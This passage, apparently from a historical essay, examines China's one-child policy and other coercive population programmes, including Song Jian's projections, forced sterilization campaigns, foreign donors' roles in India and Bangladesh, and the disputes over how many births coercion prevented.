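His starting figures were doubtful too. Fertility was already below three children per woman and had been falling fast for a decade. China Daily's *Song Jian* (2011), an admiring profile, reports that in 1977 he used the previous ten years' average growth rate, 2.5 percent, to conclude that China would have four billion people by 2050. A fixed-rate projection is a fair way to show what would happen if nothing changed, but China's growth rate had already dropped to 1.57 percent by 1975.

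### What the model left out

Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song had "treated population like a missile". His equations didn't account for what parents would do when the government refused them a second child, such as hide pregnancies or bribe officials. They also left out the suffering that enforcement would cause, which is the *C* in the argument from emergency.

The model could have dealt with ageing, because Olsder had originally asked how to correct the age structure of an island with too many old people. He and Strijbos had also tried to keep the age distribution from becoming economically undesirable. Chinese leaders discussed the danger that one-child families would leave the country short of workers, soldiers and people to care for the old, but decided that economic growth mattered more. In their open letter of September 1980, they assured party members that the policy could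 change in thirty years.

Social scientists had milder plans. *Five recommendations for controlling population growth in China* (1980), by Liu Zheng and two colleagues, combined political education with economic measures. It proposed tying jobs, food rations, wages and health care to family planning, and protecting the living standards of old people. The scheme was hardly voluntary, but it relied on rewards and penalties rather than operations. Another critic, Liang Zhongtang, argued in the key meetings that rural families would find having only one child unthinkable.

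These men were at a disadvantage because demography and sociology had practically ceased to exist in China under Mao, while most defence scientists had been able to keep working, as Greenhalgh explains in *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010). Song had fast computers and a powerful patron, Qian Xuesen, who had been Mao's trusted science adviser. Deng Xiaoping, the new leader, had promised to raise income per person several times over by 2000, and Song's graphs seemed to show exactly what that required. Liang could offer only his knowledge of villages, but he was right about them. In 1985 Greenhalgh and John Bongaarts calculated that a limit of two well-spaced children could have brought fertility to replacement level or close to it.

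It is harder to say whether China would have had a one-child policy without Song. Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song persuaded the leaders they had no alternative. But they were already considering a one-child limit in 1978. That October the government adopted the slogan "one is best, two at most", and launched a compulsory campaign the following June, according to *Are only-children different?*. Both steps came before Song's reports. Olsder thinks the policy would have come anyway, perhaps later or in a different form.

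No minutes of the decisive meetings are public, so every account depends heavily on participants' memories. Most likely, China's leaders wanted a stricter limit for economic reasons and Song's projections helped them dismiss the case for two children. Western alarm about population therefore contributed to the policy, through the Club of Rome rather than Ehrlich, but mainly by making objections look unscientific.

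### Permits, penalties and the drive of 1983

The open letter asked party members to voluntarily limit themselves to one child, but the limit soon became compulsory for most people. Couples needed an official permit to have a baby. Women in the cities had gynaecological examinations monthly or quarterly, and if a doctor found a pregnancy without a permit, officials pressed for an immediate abortion. Couples who refused could be fined or lose their jobs, their housing or the right to live in the city. Couples who complied received free health care and priority in school admissions.

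The penalties varied because provinces wrote many of the rules. Some provinces withheld bonuses or pay rises from parents who had a second child, and some restricted that child's schooling or health care. China's ethnic minorities, roughly a tenth of the population, were exempt from the one-child limit throughout.

Villagers had better reasons to resist than city workers, who mostly had pensions. A farming couple depended on a son in old age, since a daughter usually moved to her husband's village and was expected to put his family first. Keyfitz, who toured communes in January 1982, also heard the argument that halving the number of children would halve the number of young people looking for work in fifteen or twenty years. Unemployment was a serious concern, but much less severe than famine.

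In late 1982 the government responded to resistance with a mass sterilization campaign. Its aim was to eliminate all third and later births.

| Year | Abortions (millions) | Intrauterine devices inserted (millions) | Sterilizations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 1.7 (women only) |
| 1973 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 3.0 (women only) |
| 1979 | 7.9 | – | 5.3 (women only) |
| 1983 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 20.7 |

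In 1983, surgeons in China performed two and a half times as many sterilizations as Indian surgeons had in 1976–77. That year, the United Nations gave one of its first two population awards to the head of the Chinese programme. In some villages, teams of doctors and party officials arrived without warning, forced women onto trucks and operated on them in the nearest town. As in India, officials had targets for operations as well as for births. They sterilized many women who had finished having children years before and were already using contraception reliably.

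Fertility dropped in 1980, rose again, and then fluctuated for most of the decade. A new marriage law in 1980 partly undid the government's earlier work by making it easier to marry below the ages set in the 1970s, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. Officials had focused on the number of children and neglected the goal of later marriage.

### One son or two children

Reports of infanticide and fear of unrest led Beijing to relax the rules in 1984. In most rural areas, a couple whose first child was a girl could have a second, usually after a wait of several years. Jiangsu and Sichuan, two of the most populous provinces, kept the one-child limit for almost everyone, including villagers. If everybody had obeyed the local rules of the late 1990s, nearly two-thirds of the population would have had one child.

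Many people did not obey the policy. Village officials often wanted more children themselves, and they found it easier to send false figures to Beijing than to enforce the policy on their neighbours. The government tightened its control after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed his birth target could lose a promotion or his post, however well the local economy was doing. Bihar's chief secretary had threatened health workers in much the same way in 1976, with similar results. Chinese officials destroyed the houses of couples who resisted, or locked up their parents until the couples gave in.

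In 1995 the government banned seven coercive practices, including beating people, destroying crops and punishing relatives. The list is good evidence of what officials had been doing. The abuses became less common but did not stop. In 2012 local officials forced Feng Jianmei to abort a seven-month pregnancy, and a photograph of her in hospital beside the dead baby spread across the Chinese internet.

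### Missing girls and hidden children

Nobody knows how many abortions were forced. Waning reports an estimate of more than 330 million abortions since the 1970s, but that figure includes abortions that women chose freely, and the official records did not distinguish these from forced ones.

The policy's effect on girls can be measured by the sex ratio at birth. Normally, 105 or 106 boys are born for every 100 girls. In China the ratio rose from about 108 in the early 1980s to around 120 in the mid-2000s, as ultrasound let parents learn the sex of a fetus and abort girls. It had fallen to 111 by the 2020 census, which found about 35 million more men than women.

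Birth limits were not the only cause of the sex imbalance. South Korean parents also aborted many girls in the 1980s and 1990s, although their government did not limit births. But a couple allowed only one child has an even chance of not having a son, whereas a couple allowed four will probably have one without sex selection. The economist Avraham Ebenstein found in 2010 that the imbalance was greater where fines for extra children were higher, as we would expect if the limits made it worse.

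Some of the missing girls were alive but unregistered. Yong Cai and William Lavely estimated that nearly 13 million girls born since 1980 were missing from the 2000 census, of whom about 8.5 million had never been born or had died. Shi Yaojiang and John Kennedy later found about four million more 20-year-olds in 2010 than births recorded in 1990. According to the Hoover Institution, United Nations figures suggest that the 2010 census may also have missed well over a quarter of girls under 15.

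In 2010 China had about 13 million people without household registration, many of them born outside the policy's birth limits. Without registration, they could not easily attend school, see a doctor, take a formal job or marry. The government did not order officials to register them all until the winter of 2015–16.

China is also ageing quickly. *China's Demographic Outlook* (Global Coalition on Aging, 2019) projects that the number of people aged 50 and over will grow by about 250 million between 2015 and 2040, while the number under 50 will shrink by about as much. Keyfitz warned in 1982 that the one-child family would create an awkward burden around 2040, when the large generation born in the 1960s would be old. The policy is not the only cause, since births had already fallen steeply in the 1970s, and rising incomes and schooling would have lowered them further without it.

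### Why the limit lasted until 2015

Chinese fertility fell below replacement in about 1990 and stayed there. A government worried only about population size could have lifted the one-child limit within a few years.

Beijing had trouble telling whether fertility had fallen, partly because of the coercion itself. The 1990 census found more people than the plan allowed, which convinced leaders that officials had been lax. When a 1995 survey put fertility at 1.4 births per woman, many Chinese demographers doubted it. Parents had reason to hide children and officials had reason to report success, so nobody could be sure whether women were having fewer babies or just reporting fewer.

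The programme's officials also defended it, since they had careers to protect, and credited it with preventing 400 million births. Fines were another source of support, bringing in about 20 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) across 24 provinces in 2012, according to figures obtained by the lawyer Wu Youshui. Greenhalgh believes that leaders realized early on that the policy was a terrible mistake but could not admit it publicly. In 2001, when fertility had been below replacement for a decade, they put the limit into national law.

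By then, Chinese demographers had been arguing for years that fewer births could not be the only goal. In 2012 a think tank close to the government recommended phasing out the limit by 2015. In 2013 the government merged the birth planning commission into the health ministry and let couples have two children if either parent was an only child. On 29 October 2015 the party announced that every couple could have two children. Leaders had suggested in 1980 that thirty years of the limit might be enough.

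### Paying for births

The government raised the limit to three children in 2021 and abolished the fines, but few couples responded. Births had risen briefly in 2016, then fell to 10.6 million in 2021 and 9.5 million in 2024. The National Bureau of Statistics reported about 7.9 million births and more than 11 million deaths in 2025. The United Nations estimated the 2023 fertility rate at 1.00 births per woman.

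China's population could now fall to Song's target, although the government is trying to prevent the decline. Pacific Research Institute (2025) cites the United Nations' central projection of 633 million people in China in 2100, with a range of 404 to 890 million.

The former one-child limit may be making it harder for China to raise its birth rate. In *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, Chen and Gietel-Basten (2025) compared people in Chinese cities born just before and just after 1980. The likelihood of being an only child rose suddenly for those born after, but the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Growing up without siblings lowered the number of children they considered ideal. This is good evidence for people born around 1980, though the number of children people call ideal may differ from the number they decide to have. South Korea and Taiwan have reached similar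 or lower fertility without a one-child limit, so the high cost of raising children and the demands of work probably matter more.

Since 2025 the central government has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year, about $500, for each child under three. That autumn it also made the last year of kindergarten free. In January 2026 it began charging value-added tax on condoms and contraceptive pills, which it had exempted for three decades. Official plans to raise the birth rate also include reducing abortions that are not medically necessary. Denying women abortions would be coercive in a way the payments are not, because it would take away their choice about whether to give birth.

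## Foreign donors, targets and payments

Foreign donors gave money, equipment and advice to the population programmes of India and China, but did not run either one. Their grants were usually small compared with what the governments spent, so most of their influence was on how the governments spent their own money.

### The Ford Foundation in Delhi

In the 1950s Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, expected economic development to slow population growth. Hannah Johnson recounts that his American advisers argued instead that slower population growth would bring development. His health minister, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, was a follower of Gandhi and uneasy about contraception. Douglas Ensminger, the head of the Ford Foundation's Delhi office, visited her in March 1955, and after an hour she asked him to find experts who could advise her.

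Ensminger had prepared for that request. According to Prakash, John D. Rockefeller III, who founded the Population Council in 1952, had already promised to pay two consultants himself, so that they would not seem to represent the Ford or Rockefeller foundations. The consultants recommended a semi-autonomous family planning body inside the health ministry, and the government set one up in 1956.

For 1961 to 1966, Ford's board approved $5 million for family planning in India. The Indian government budgeted 270 million rupees, about $57 million at the exchange rate of the time. Ford's influence was greater than its share of the money because it placed consultants in the ministry and paid for training, research and pilot projects. In 1965 a Population Council staff member wrote that several Indians had told him their government did whatever Ford said about family planning. They may have been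 exaggerating out of resentment.

That year India began using a cheap plastic intrauterine device that the Population Council had helped to test. In a report reproduced by the Indian public health institute NHSRC (2021), a government committee wrote that the device made "target oriented programming" possible. Officials could count insertions, but not how often couples used a condom. The committee wanted a target for every area and period, with money and staff to match.

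In 1966 the Indian government also adopted payments for devices and sterilizations, which the Population Council, the Ford Foundation and the World Bank had been recommending. The payments that India raised in 1976 therefore came partly from foreign advice. Indian officials were largely responsible for the sterilization camps and the threats to health workers' jobs.

In a 1970 interim report to the government, Ford's advisers warned that India would add 130 million people in a decade and that the economy could not support the increase. They raised the possibility of compulsory sterilization and wrote that the urgency of the problem "may well warrant action along these lines". India added about 135 million people between the 1971 and 1981 censuses, and its economy still grew, though slowly.

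### What a prevented birth was worth

Donors also had an economic argument for population control. In June 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told a United Nations gathering in San Francisco that less than five dollars invested in population control was worth a hundred invested in economic growth. This argument came from economists such as Stephen Enke, who had proposed in 1960 that governments pay people to limit their families. In 1966 Enke claimed that money spent on slowing population growth could raise income per person a hundred times as effectively as ordinary investment.

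Enke treated a birth like an investment project. A child consumes for years before producing anything, and economists discount later gains because money available now can earn a return in the meantime. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a child costs $50 a year for fifteen years and then, for forty years, produces $60 a year more than he or she consumes. At a discount rate *i*, the birth is worth

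*V* = −Σ 50/(1 + *i*)^*t* (for *t* from 1 to 15) + Σ 60/(1 + *i*)^*t* (for *t* from 16 to 55).

| Discount rate | Cost of childhood | Value of later surplus | Value of the birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $750 | $2,400 | +$1,650 |
| 3% | $597 | $890 | +$293 |
| 5% | $519 | $495 | −$24 |
| 10% | $380 | $140 | −$240 |
| 15% | $292 | $49 | −$243 |

If the programme spends $12 to prevent a birth, it appears to return $240 at a discount rate of 10 percent, which is Johnson's ratio of twenty to one. At 3 percent, preventing the same birth costs the country $293 on top of the $12.

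The result depends mainly on the discount rate. At 10 percent, the adult would have to produce $162 a year more than he or she consumed for the birth to break even, over three times the yearly cost of the child. Economists used rates of 10 percent or more because capital was scarce in poor countries and good projects there could earn that much. But a dollar that earns 10 percent becomes $117 after fifty years only if somebody keeps reinvesting all the earnings. By comparison, India's economy grew roughly tenfold between 1960 and 2010.

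The calculation also gives no weight to the parents' wish for the child or to the child's own life. Using income per person as the measure further biases the result against births. The economist Peter Bauer pointed out that by this measure the birth of a calf makes a country richer and the birth of a child makes it poorer.

Enke wanted voluntary payments, and his calculation cannot justify force. But it made large payments look like a bargain and encouraged officials to treat every operation as a birth prevented, even though an operation prevents no births if the couple would have had no more children.

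### Larger budgets

The United States became the largest donor. Reimert Ravenholt, an epidemiologist, ran the population office of the Agency for International Development (USAID) from 1966 to 1979. Congress set aside $35 million for its work in 1968, and Ravenholt had spent more than a billion dollars by the time he left. Unlike Kingsley Davis, he believed that women would have far fewer children if they could easily get contraceptives, so he bought enormous quantities of pills and condoms. In 1977 he told a newspaper that the United States hoped to make sterilization available to a quarter of the world's fertile women. Critics have often repeated this as a plan to sterilize that many women.

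The United Nations Fund for Population Activities began work in 1969, at first largely with American money. It promised China $50 million for the first half of the 1980s.

Robert McNamara, a former US defense secretary, became president of the World Bank in 1968. Under him the Bank took up population first, and nutrition and health later, according to *Disease in a debt crisis*. It raised money on private markets, so it could lend more than the World Health Organization could give in grants. *World Bank*, a paper from C-Fam, a group opposed to population programmes, puts the Bank's population loans since McNamara's time at $3 billion. C-Fam also claims that the Bank adopted Bernard Berelson's recommendations for incentives and disincentives aimed at the poor. If that refers to his 1969 article, the claim misrepresents him, because he concluded in favour of voluntary services.

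### What donors did during the Emergency

McNamara visited India from 6 to 11 November 1976, at the height of the sterilization campaign. His staff had briefed him on the campaign, and their papers are in the World Bank's *Travel briefs, India 01* (1976). In a note dated 6 October, they reported two million sterilizations between April and August and said the government was talking of a target of ten million for the following year. They described escalating pressures that "approach coercion" on public employees and on anyone who needed a government service. They assumed that some abuses were occurring and saw that the targets were drawing resources away from ordinary health care, including care for mothers and children.

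The staff still thought that if people somehow accepted the campaign, India would have "blazed a new trail". They believed no public defiance had surfaced, although police had shot protesters beside a sterilization clinic at Turkman Gate in April. In an August paper, Bank staff had noted that the government's new proposals left states free to promote compulsory sterilization, and had called the government's greater interest in population "an encouraging sign".

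Organiser's *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024), an article in a Hindu nationalist weekly, quotes McNamara as saying, "At long last, India is moving to effectively address its population problem." The remark fits the tone of his briefing. His programme for the last day of the visit included a meeting with the health minister, Karan Singh. That morning, his wife was due to see projects in two of Delhi's resettlement colonies. In colonies of this kind, officials were asking for sterilization certificates in return for plots.

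The evidence that donors also made aid conditional on sterilizations in 1976 is weak, though many accounts claim that they set such conditions. India had $2.5 billion in foreign reserves and 17 million tons of grain in store, so it depended on donors less than it had for years. Bank staff had told the government that they could not justify a general-purpose loan that year, because India had no urgent need for one. They listed exports, energy, farm investment and import controls as the topics McNamara should raise with the finance minister at the Bank's annual meeting. American development aid, suspended since 1971, did not resume until 1978.

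The Bank and its arm for the poorest countries had committed more than $3.2 billion to India in the previous five years. Their only population credit from that period, in 1972, was for $21.2 million, under 1 percent of the total, and mostly paid for clinics, training and research in two states. Capital Research Center, a conservative American group, writes that the Bank lent India $66 million for sterilization in the 1970s. That figure may come from adding a second credit of $46 million, approved in 1980. If so, most of the money came after the Emergency, and the group is wrong about what it was for.

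Connelly's *Population Control in India* uses the donor organizations' archives to trace how the country became a test case for increasingly extreme measures. It deals mainly with the years before the Emergency. Historians have far better evidence of donor pressure in 1965–66, when Johnson was releasing wheat a little at a time, than in 1976. The records from 1976 show that donors approved of the campaign, but not that they traded loans for sterilizations. That year, 8 percent of Delhi's own plan assistance to the states did depend on family planning results, which may explain some of the confusion about foreign loans.

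The World Bank was not guilty of blackmail, but it is still open to other criticism. Its staff knew that officials were using public services to pressure people, and India was its largest borrower. McNamara could have objected without threatening to withhold money.

### Bangladesh and Indonesia

Donors had more power in Bangladesh, which relied on foreign aid for most of its development budget. By late 1983, the government was paying 175 taka, about $7, to anyone who accepted sterilization. This was more than a week's wages for a farm labourer. Women also received a sari and men a lungi, a cloth wrapped around the waist. The medical staff and the person who brought in the client earned separate fees.

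USAID financed much of this. American rules barred it from paying people to be sterilized, so it classed the cash as compensation for travel and lost wages, and the clothes as surgical apparel.

In *Reproductive Rights and Wrongs* (1987), Betsy Hartmann reported that after the 1984 floods some local officials refused relief wheat to destitute women unless they agreed to sterilization. The wheat came from a programme for the poorest, and its rules did not require sterilization. Sterilizations also rose in the lean months before the harvest, when labourers had little work. The pattern resembles the one in Bihar during the 1966–67 drought.

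John Cleland and Parker Mauldin reached a milder conclusion in a 1991 study of the Bangladeshi payments for sterilization. Most clients they studied had thought about the decision, knew of other methods and wanted no more children. Money contributed to the decision for many of them, particularly men, but was rarely the only reason. Cleland and Mauldin were more worried about the recruiters' fees, which had led many people to become self-employed agents who looked for poor men and had little reason to mention other contraceptives. Interviews after sterilization probably understate regret, since people have reason to accept what they can't undo. Even so, the study suggests that at least some of the people who were paid wanted the operation.

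Indonesia paid clients much less and relied more on authority. Under President Suharto's military-backed government, officials held drives known as safaris, in which medical teams inserted large numbers of intrauterine devices, and later implants, in a few days. Village heads had targets, and police and soldiers often attended. Donald Warwick, writing in *Population and Development Review* in 1986, described how hard it was for a village woman to refuse in front of them, even if nobody touched or threatened her. A woman can stop taking a pill on her own, but she needs a trained person to remove an implant, and some Indonesian women had trouble finding anyone willing to do it. USAID and the World Bank supported the national programme.

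### When does a payment become coercion?

Defenders of payments say that an offer gives a poor person another option. A labourer who wants no more children and takes 175 taka is better off by his own judgement, and a donor who withdraws the money to protect him leaves him poorer. People also accept dangerous jobs because they need the wages, and few would call every such job coercive.

Critics answer that agreement means something different when a person is hungry. Someone who needs to eat this week may permanently give up the ability to have children, and a government that could have fed him anyway has taken advantage of his need. Vicziany made this case about India and Hartmann about Bangladesh.

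In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer separated such cases by asking whether a proposal would leave the person who refuses it worse off than he has a right to be. By that test, tying relief wheat to sterilization was plainly coercive, because the women were entitled to the wheat. So was much of the exchange of building plots for sterilization in Delhi. A plot might be a payment to a family that had always rented a room, but a family whose house the government had just demolished was in effect being made to accept sterilization to replace what it had lost.

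The test is less decisive when cash is offered in a hungry season. If people have a right to famine relief, a government that offers a starving man only money for a vasectomy is withholding something he is owed. If it feeds him first and then makes the offer, he can refuse and still eat. Donors could have insisted that food come first. They could also have paid the same travel money to everyone who came to a clinic, whatever the person chose, and nothing to recruiters. Fewer people would have been sterilized, and the size of the drop would have shown how many sterilizations depended on the payments. In Peru in the 1990s, health workers under quotas were again offering food for sterilization.

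### The award of 1983

In 1983 the United Nations gave its first population awards to Indira Gandhi, again India's prime minister, and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's birth planning and that year's mass sterilization drive. The secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, praised the winners for carrying out population policies on a massive scale. Theodore Schultz, a Nobel prize-winning economist who had advised the award committee, dissociated himself from the choice. Beijing replaced Qian within months, after his campaign caused widespread anger in the villages.

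Reports of forced abortions in China and the domestic dispute over abortion did more than the award to turn the US government against the UN fund. In 1984 President Reagan's administration announced that it would stop supporting foreign organizations that performed or promoted abortion. The next year Congress barred money for any organization that the president judged to be supporting or helping to manage a programme of coercive abortion or involuntary sterilization. The government withheld $10 million from the UN fund in 1985 and its whole contribution from 1986 until 1993.

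The fund replied that its money in China paid for census computers, training and contraceptive production, and none of it went to abortions. That may be true, but by giving the award, the United Nations had already shown Chinese officials that it approved of their methods. The American cuts did little to change those methods. Voluntary programmes in other countries lost money, but China paid for nearly all of its own programme and kept the one-child limit for another thirty years.

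## How many births coercion prevented

Chinese officials defended the one-child limit against critics by saying that it had prevented 400 million births. Any such figure depends on a counterfactual, an estimate of how many births there would have been without the policy. Demographers have used several counterfactuals, and their estimates of prevented births range from about 400 million to zero.

### How to count births that did not happen

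To estimate births averted, demographers take the birth rate women of each age would have had without the policy and subtract their actual rate. They multiply the difference by the number of women of that age, then add up the results for all ages and years.

Song Jian's projections used *W* for the number of women, *h* for the share of childbearing at each age and *β* for the total fertility rate. If *β*′ and *W*′ are the values without the policy, the births averted in year *t* are

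(*β*′ − *β*) × Σ *h*(*a*) *W*(*a*, *t*) + *β*′ × Σ *h*(*a*) (*W*′(*a*, *t*) − *W*(*a*, *t*)).

The part before the plus sign counts children whom living women did not have, and the part after it counts children that women who were never born would have had. This second part is zero for about fifteen years and then grows.

A hypothetical country has a million women at every age from 15 to 49, so one more child per woman means a million more births a year. Its government limits births, and fertility falls steadily from 5 to 2 children per woman over twenty years. In two neighbouring countries without limits, fertility also starts at 5 but falls to 2.5 in one and 3.5 in the other. Either might show what would have happened without the policy. We also assume that fertility without the policy would have reached 2 soon afterwards, and we ignore deaths.

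| Neighbour used as the counterfactual | Average gap over twenty years | Births averted in twenty years | Births averted later, to daughters never born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility falls to 2.5 | 0.25 | 5 million | 5 million |
| Fertility falls to 3.5 | 0.75 | 15 million | 15 million |

Choosing the other neighbour triples the answer. Waiting another generation doubles it, even if the government abolishes the limit after twenty years.

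Estimates for China have varied just as much. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China’s Birth Restrictions*, lists several for roughly 1970 to 1990. A Chinese researcher estimated that 400 million births were averted, assuming that fertility would have stayed at 5.8 births per woman. A former head of the birth planning commission put the number at 200 million. In 1992 Goodkind estimated 110 million by comparing China with Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and 155 million by comparing it with Vietnam.

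Another problem is that a girl whose parents never registered her looks like a prevented birth, so estimates of prevented births that use Chinese records without adjustment are too high. Goodkind reduced this risk by using fertility figures for China that are higher than most others.

### The straight line behind 400 million

The official claim goes back to a study that China's family planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. China's birth rate was 37.0 per thousand people in 1950 and 33.4 in 1970. The study fitted a straight line to the rates from those twenty years and extended it to 1998, which gave a projected rate of 28.4. The actual rate that year was 15.6. The study attributed the whole gap since 1970 to birth limits and so estimated that they had averted 338 million births.

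Birth rates before 1970 did not follow anything like a straight line. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, point out that the rate was 34.0 in 1957, 18.2 in the famine year of 1961 and 43.4 in 1963. They also report that in 2006 the minister in charge of the commission announced 400 million births averted between 1970 and 2005. By then censuses and surveys showed very low fertility, and people were asking whether China still needed his agency. He said that the figure left out births prevented by economic development, although the straight-line method could not separate them. In 2009 a vice minister repeated the number at the climate conference in Copenhagen but gave the starting date as 1980, which credited the one-child limit with births averted in the 1970s as well.

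The sociologists Martin Whyte, Feng Wang and Yong Cai had examined this calculation in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, and called the claim that the policy had prevented 400 million births "entirely bogus". They compared it with the record of the sixteen countries that had at least a million people, birth rates close to China's in 1970 and complete data, including Brazil, South Korea, Thailand and Venezuela. None of these countries had compulsory birth limits, yet their average birth rate fell from 35.6 in 1970 to 22.0 in 1998, well below the line's 28.4. They also objected that most of China's fertility decline came before 1980, and that incomes and schooling rose faster in China than in any of the sixteen, which would have lowered births anyway.

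They were right about the method, but their comparison lowers the total only modestly. If we replace the straight line with the average of the sixteen countries, and assume that the average fell steadily between the years they give, the total falls by about 60 million births, from 338 million to some 280 million for the whole period since 1970. Their better objections are that officials attributed the effects of the 1970s campaign to the one-child limit, and the effects of development to birth limits.

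### Vietnam, India and the sixteen countries

Goodkind, an analyst at the US Census Bureau who published the article independently, accepted that the straight line fell too slowly. But the critics had never calculated a total from their own sixteen countries, so he did. He started with China's 814 million people in 1970 and projected the population forward using the fertility of the sixteen countries, then again using the fertility of Vietnam and India. He counted people instead of births, so his figures leave out children who would have died.

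| Fertility path | Children per woman, 1980 | Children per woman, 1995 | Children per woman, 2015 | People averted by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, actual | 2.24 | 1.78 | 1.60 | – |
| Vietnam | 4.13 | 2.18 | 1.94 | 362 million |
| Sixteen countries | 4.60 | 2.78 | 1.86 | 520 million |
| India | 5.19 | 3.60 | 2.40 | 940 million |

Goodkind treats the Indian path as an upper limit because Indians had much less schooling than Chinese people. He considers 360 to 520 million the most defensible range. At the top of that range, China would have had 1.87 billion people in 2015 instead of 1.35 billion.

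He thinks Vietnam is the best single comparison. It borders China and shares its Confucian heritage, one-party communist rule and later market reforms. But Vietnam adopted a two-child policy in the late 1980s, with fines that were typically two to seven months' income, compared with two to seven years' income in China. From then on, comparing the two countries shows the effect of harsh coercion relative to milder coercion, not the full effect of coercion.

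Wang and colleagues object that Vietnam fell far behind China economically. Income per person in China was twice Vietnam's by 2000 and more than three times as high by 2015, and China urbanized much faster. They suggest comparing China with Thailand instead. Thai fertility has closely tracked China's since the mid-1980s, and Thailand never had a coercive policy.

Goodkind also projected that the averted population would reach 945 million by 2060 if China would otherwise have followed the path of the sixteen countries, mostly because daughters who were never born would have had children and grandchildren. The arithmetic is sound, but a distant end date can make almost any policy's effect look enormous. Wang and colleagues point out that assuming three children per woman, as Song Jian did, would mean crediting the one-child limit with averting more than three billion births by 2080.

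Hvistendahl (2017), in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, reported calls for the journal Demography to withdraw the article. The journal instead published the comment by Wang and colleagues and another by Greenhalgh, *Making Demography Astonishing*. Goodkind (2018) then replied in *If Science Had Come First*.

### A jump to 4.6 children

Goodkind's most disputed claim was how he divided the 520 million between the two Chinese policies. He estimated that the 1970s "later, longer, fewer" campaign had left China with 73 million fewer children under ten by 1980. By 2015, he projected, that missing group and its descendants would have numbered 122 million. He attributed the remaining 397 million to the one-child era, a figure that almost exactly matched the official claim.

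This division depends on what would have happened in 1980 without the one-child limit. Chinese women were having about 2.8 children in 1979, while the path of the sixteen countries was at 4.6 in 1980. Attributing the entire gap from 1980 onwards to the one-child limit means assuming that, without it, fertility would have risen to 4.6 in a single year. Wang and colleagues reproduced Goodkind's result and confirmed that it requires this jump.

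Goodkind gave reasons to expect fertility to rebound. The break-up of collective farms weakened officials' control over villagers and gave parents more reason to want sons. The government also let people marry younger from 1980, and couples who had put off having children in the 1970s were likely to catch up. Fertility did rise in the early 1980s, from 2.24 to 2.66 in his series, even under the one-child limit. But, as Wang and colleagues reply, officials relaxed the marriage rules because they thought the new limit had made late marriage unnecessary. Without the limit, they would probably have kept those rules.

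Wang and colleagues then reran the projection with smaller rebounds. They did not offer the results as their own estimates, since they believe no simple projection can be accurate.

| Fertility in 1980 without the one-child limit | Averted by 2015, path of the sixteen countries | Averted by 2015, Vietnamese path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (sixteen countries) or 4.13 (Vietnam) | 379 million | 245 million |
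| 4.0 | 305 million | 233 million |
| 3.5 | 239 million | 181 million |
| 3.0 | 173 million | 130 million |

A rebound to between 3.0 and 3.5 is much more plausible than one to 4.6, so by this method the one-child limit averted perhaps 130 to 240 million people by 2015. Even this range may be too high, because both paths assume that after 1980 China's fertility would have fallen only as fast as in countries that were growing more slowly. They also leave out the most likely alternative to the one-child limit, that the government would have continued its 1970s campaign.

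Yicheng county, in Shanxi province, tried something like that alternative. From the mid-1980s it allowed couples two children if they married late and spaced the births, and its fertility stayed low. Opponents of the one-child limit took this as evidence that China had not needed it. Goodkind cites later fieldwork which found that officials in Yicheng were highly coercive too, and that the county's birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s. Wang and colleagues distrust those early birth rates because they show no trace of the great famine. Yicheng's experience suggests that a two-child limit could have kept fertility down, but it cannot show what couples would have done with no limit.

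### Crackdown or boom?

Goodkind argues that development cannot explain why China's fertility fell from about 2.2 children per woman in 1990 to around 1.5 a decade later, because the fall came too early. In 1991 Beijing made local officials personally answerable for birth targets, and most of the decline had happened by the middle of the decade, before most of the rise in incomes. When income per person in China first passed $3,000, around 2000, women were having 1.5 children. At the same income, Vietnamese women were having 1.9, and women in six other Asian countries were having at least 2.1. Taiwan's fertility did not fall to 1.5 until 2001, when Taiwan was about nine times as rich as China.

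Wang and colleagues reply that fertility does not fall to 1.5 at any particular income. The countries on Goodkind's list reached that level at incomes between $3,000 and $38,000. Wang and colleagues argue that female schooling and child survival predict fertility better, and that China did well on both while it was still poor. In 1976, China's fertility was close to what those two measures would predict.

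In the early 1990s, fertility fell right after the crackdown, which supports Goodkind's account of that period. Thailand reached the same low fertility without force, but it was considerably richer than China in 1990, so its example cannot show that China's fertility would have fallen as fast without coercion. Goodkind concludes that without the penalties most mothers would have had two children, and that the average per mother would have been half a child higher.

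He also argues that births barely rose after the government relaxed the limit because two decades of enforcement had taught parents to want small families. The finding that people who grew up as only children want fewer children themselves gives this explanation some support. If he is right, coercion kept preventing births after the penalties ended. But we would also expect births to barely rise if development had been keeping families small all along.

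### A synthetic China

*Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* compares China with a "synthetic China", a weighted mix of other countries, to avoid picking a comparison country by hand. A computer searched 63 countries for the mix that best matched China before each policy in fertility, life expectancy, schooling, income and a few other measures. The mix's later fertility shows what China's might have been without the policy.

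The mix for the years before 1973 was 37 percent India, 21 percent Jordan, 15 percent Thailand and 10 percent Ireland, with small shares of other countries. After the Chinese government formally announced "later, longer, fewer" in 1973, China's fertility fell much faster than the mix's. By the end of the 1970s, China had about 85 million fewer people than it would otherwise have had, with a margin of error from 60 to 94 million.

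For the one-child limit, the computer chose a new mix of countries to match China's record from 1973 to 1979, so the mix shows what might have happened if the earlier campaign had continued. South Korea made up three-quarters of it. After 1979, fertility in this synthetic China stayed close to fertility in the real one. By 2015 the synthetic China had 70 million fewer people than the real China, which, taken literally, would mean that the one-child limit had increased the population.

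That odd result is a reason to be cautious about the method. The gap is within the range that chance could produce, so the study did not detect an effect, which is weaker evidence than showing that the effect was small. The matching on income was also poor. The study's averages make its synthetic China of the 1970s more than two and a half times as rich as the real one. Richer countries tend to have fewer children, so this probably makes the one-child limit look less effective than it was. When the researchers limited the comparison to countries that earlier scholars had considered similar to China, even the effect of the 1970s campaign was no longer statistically significant.

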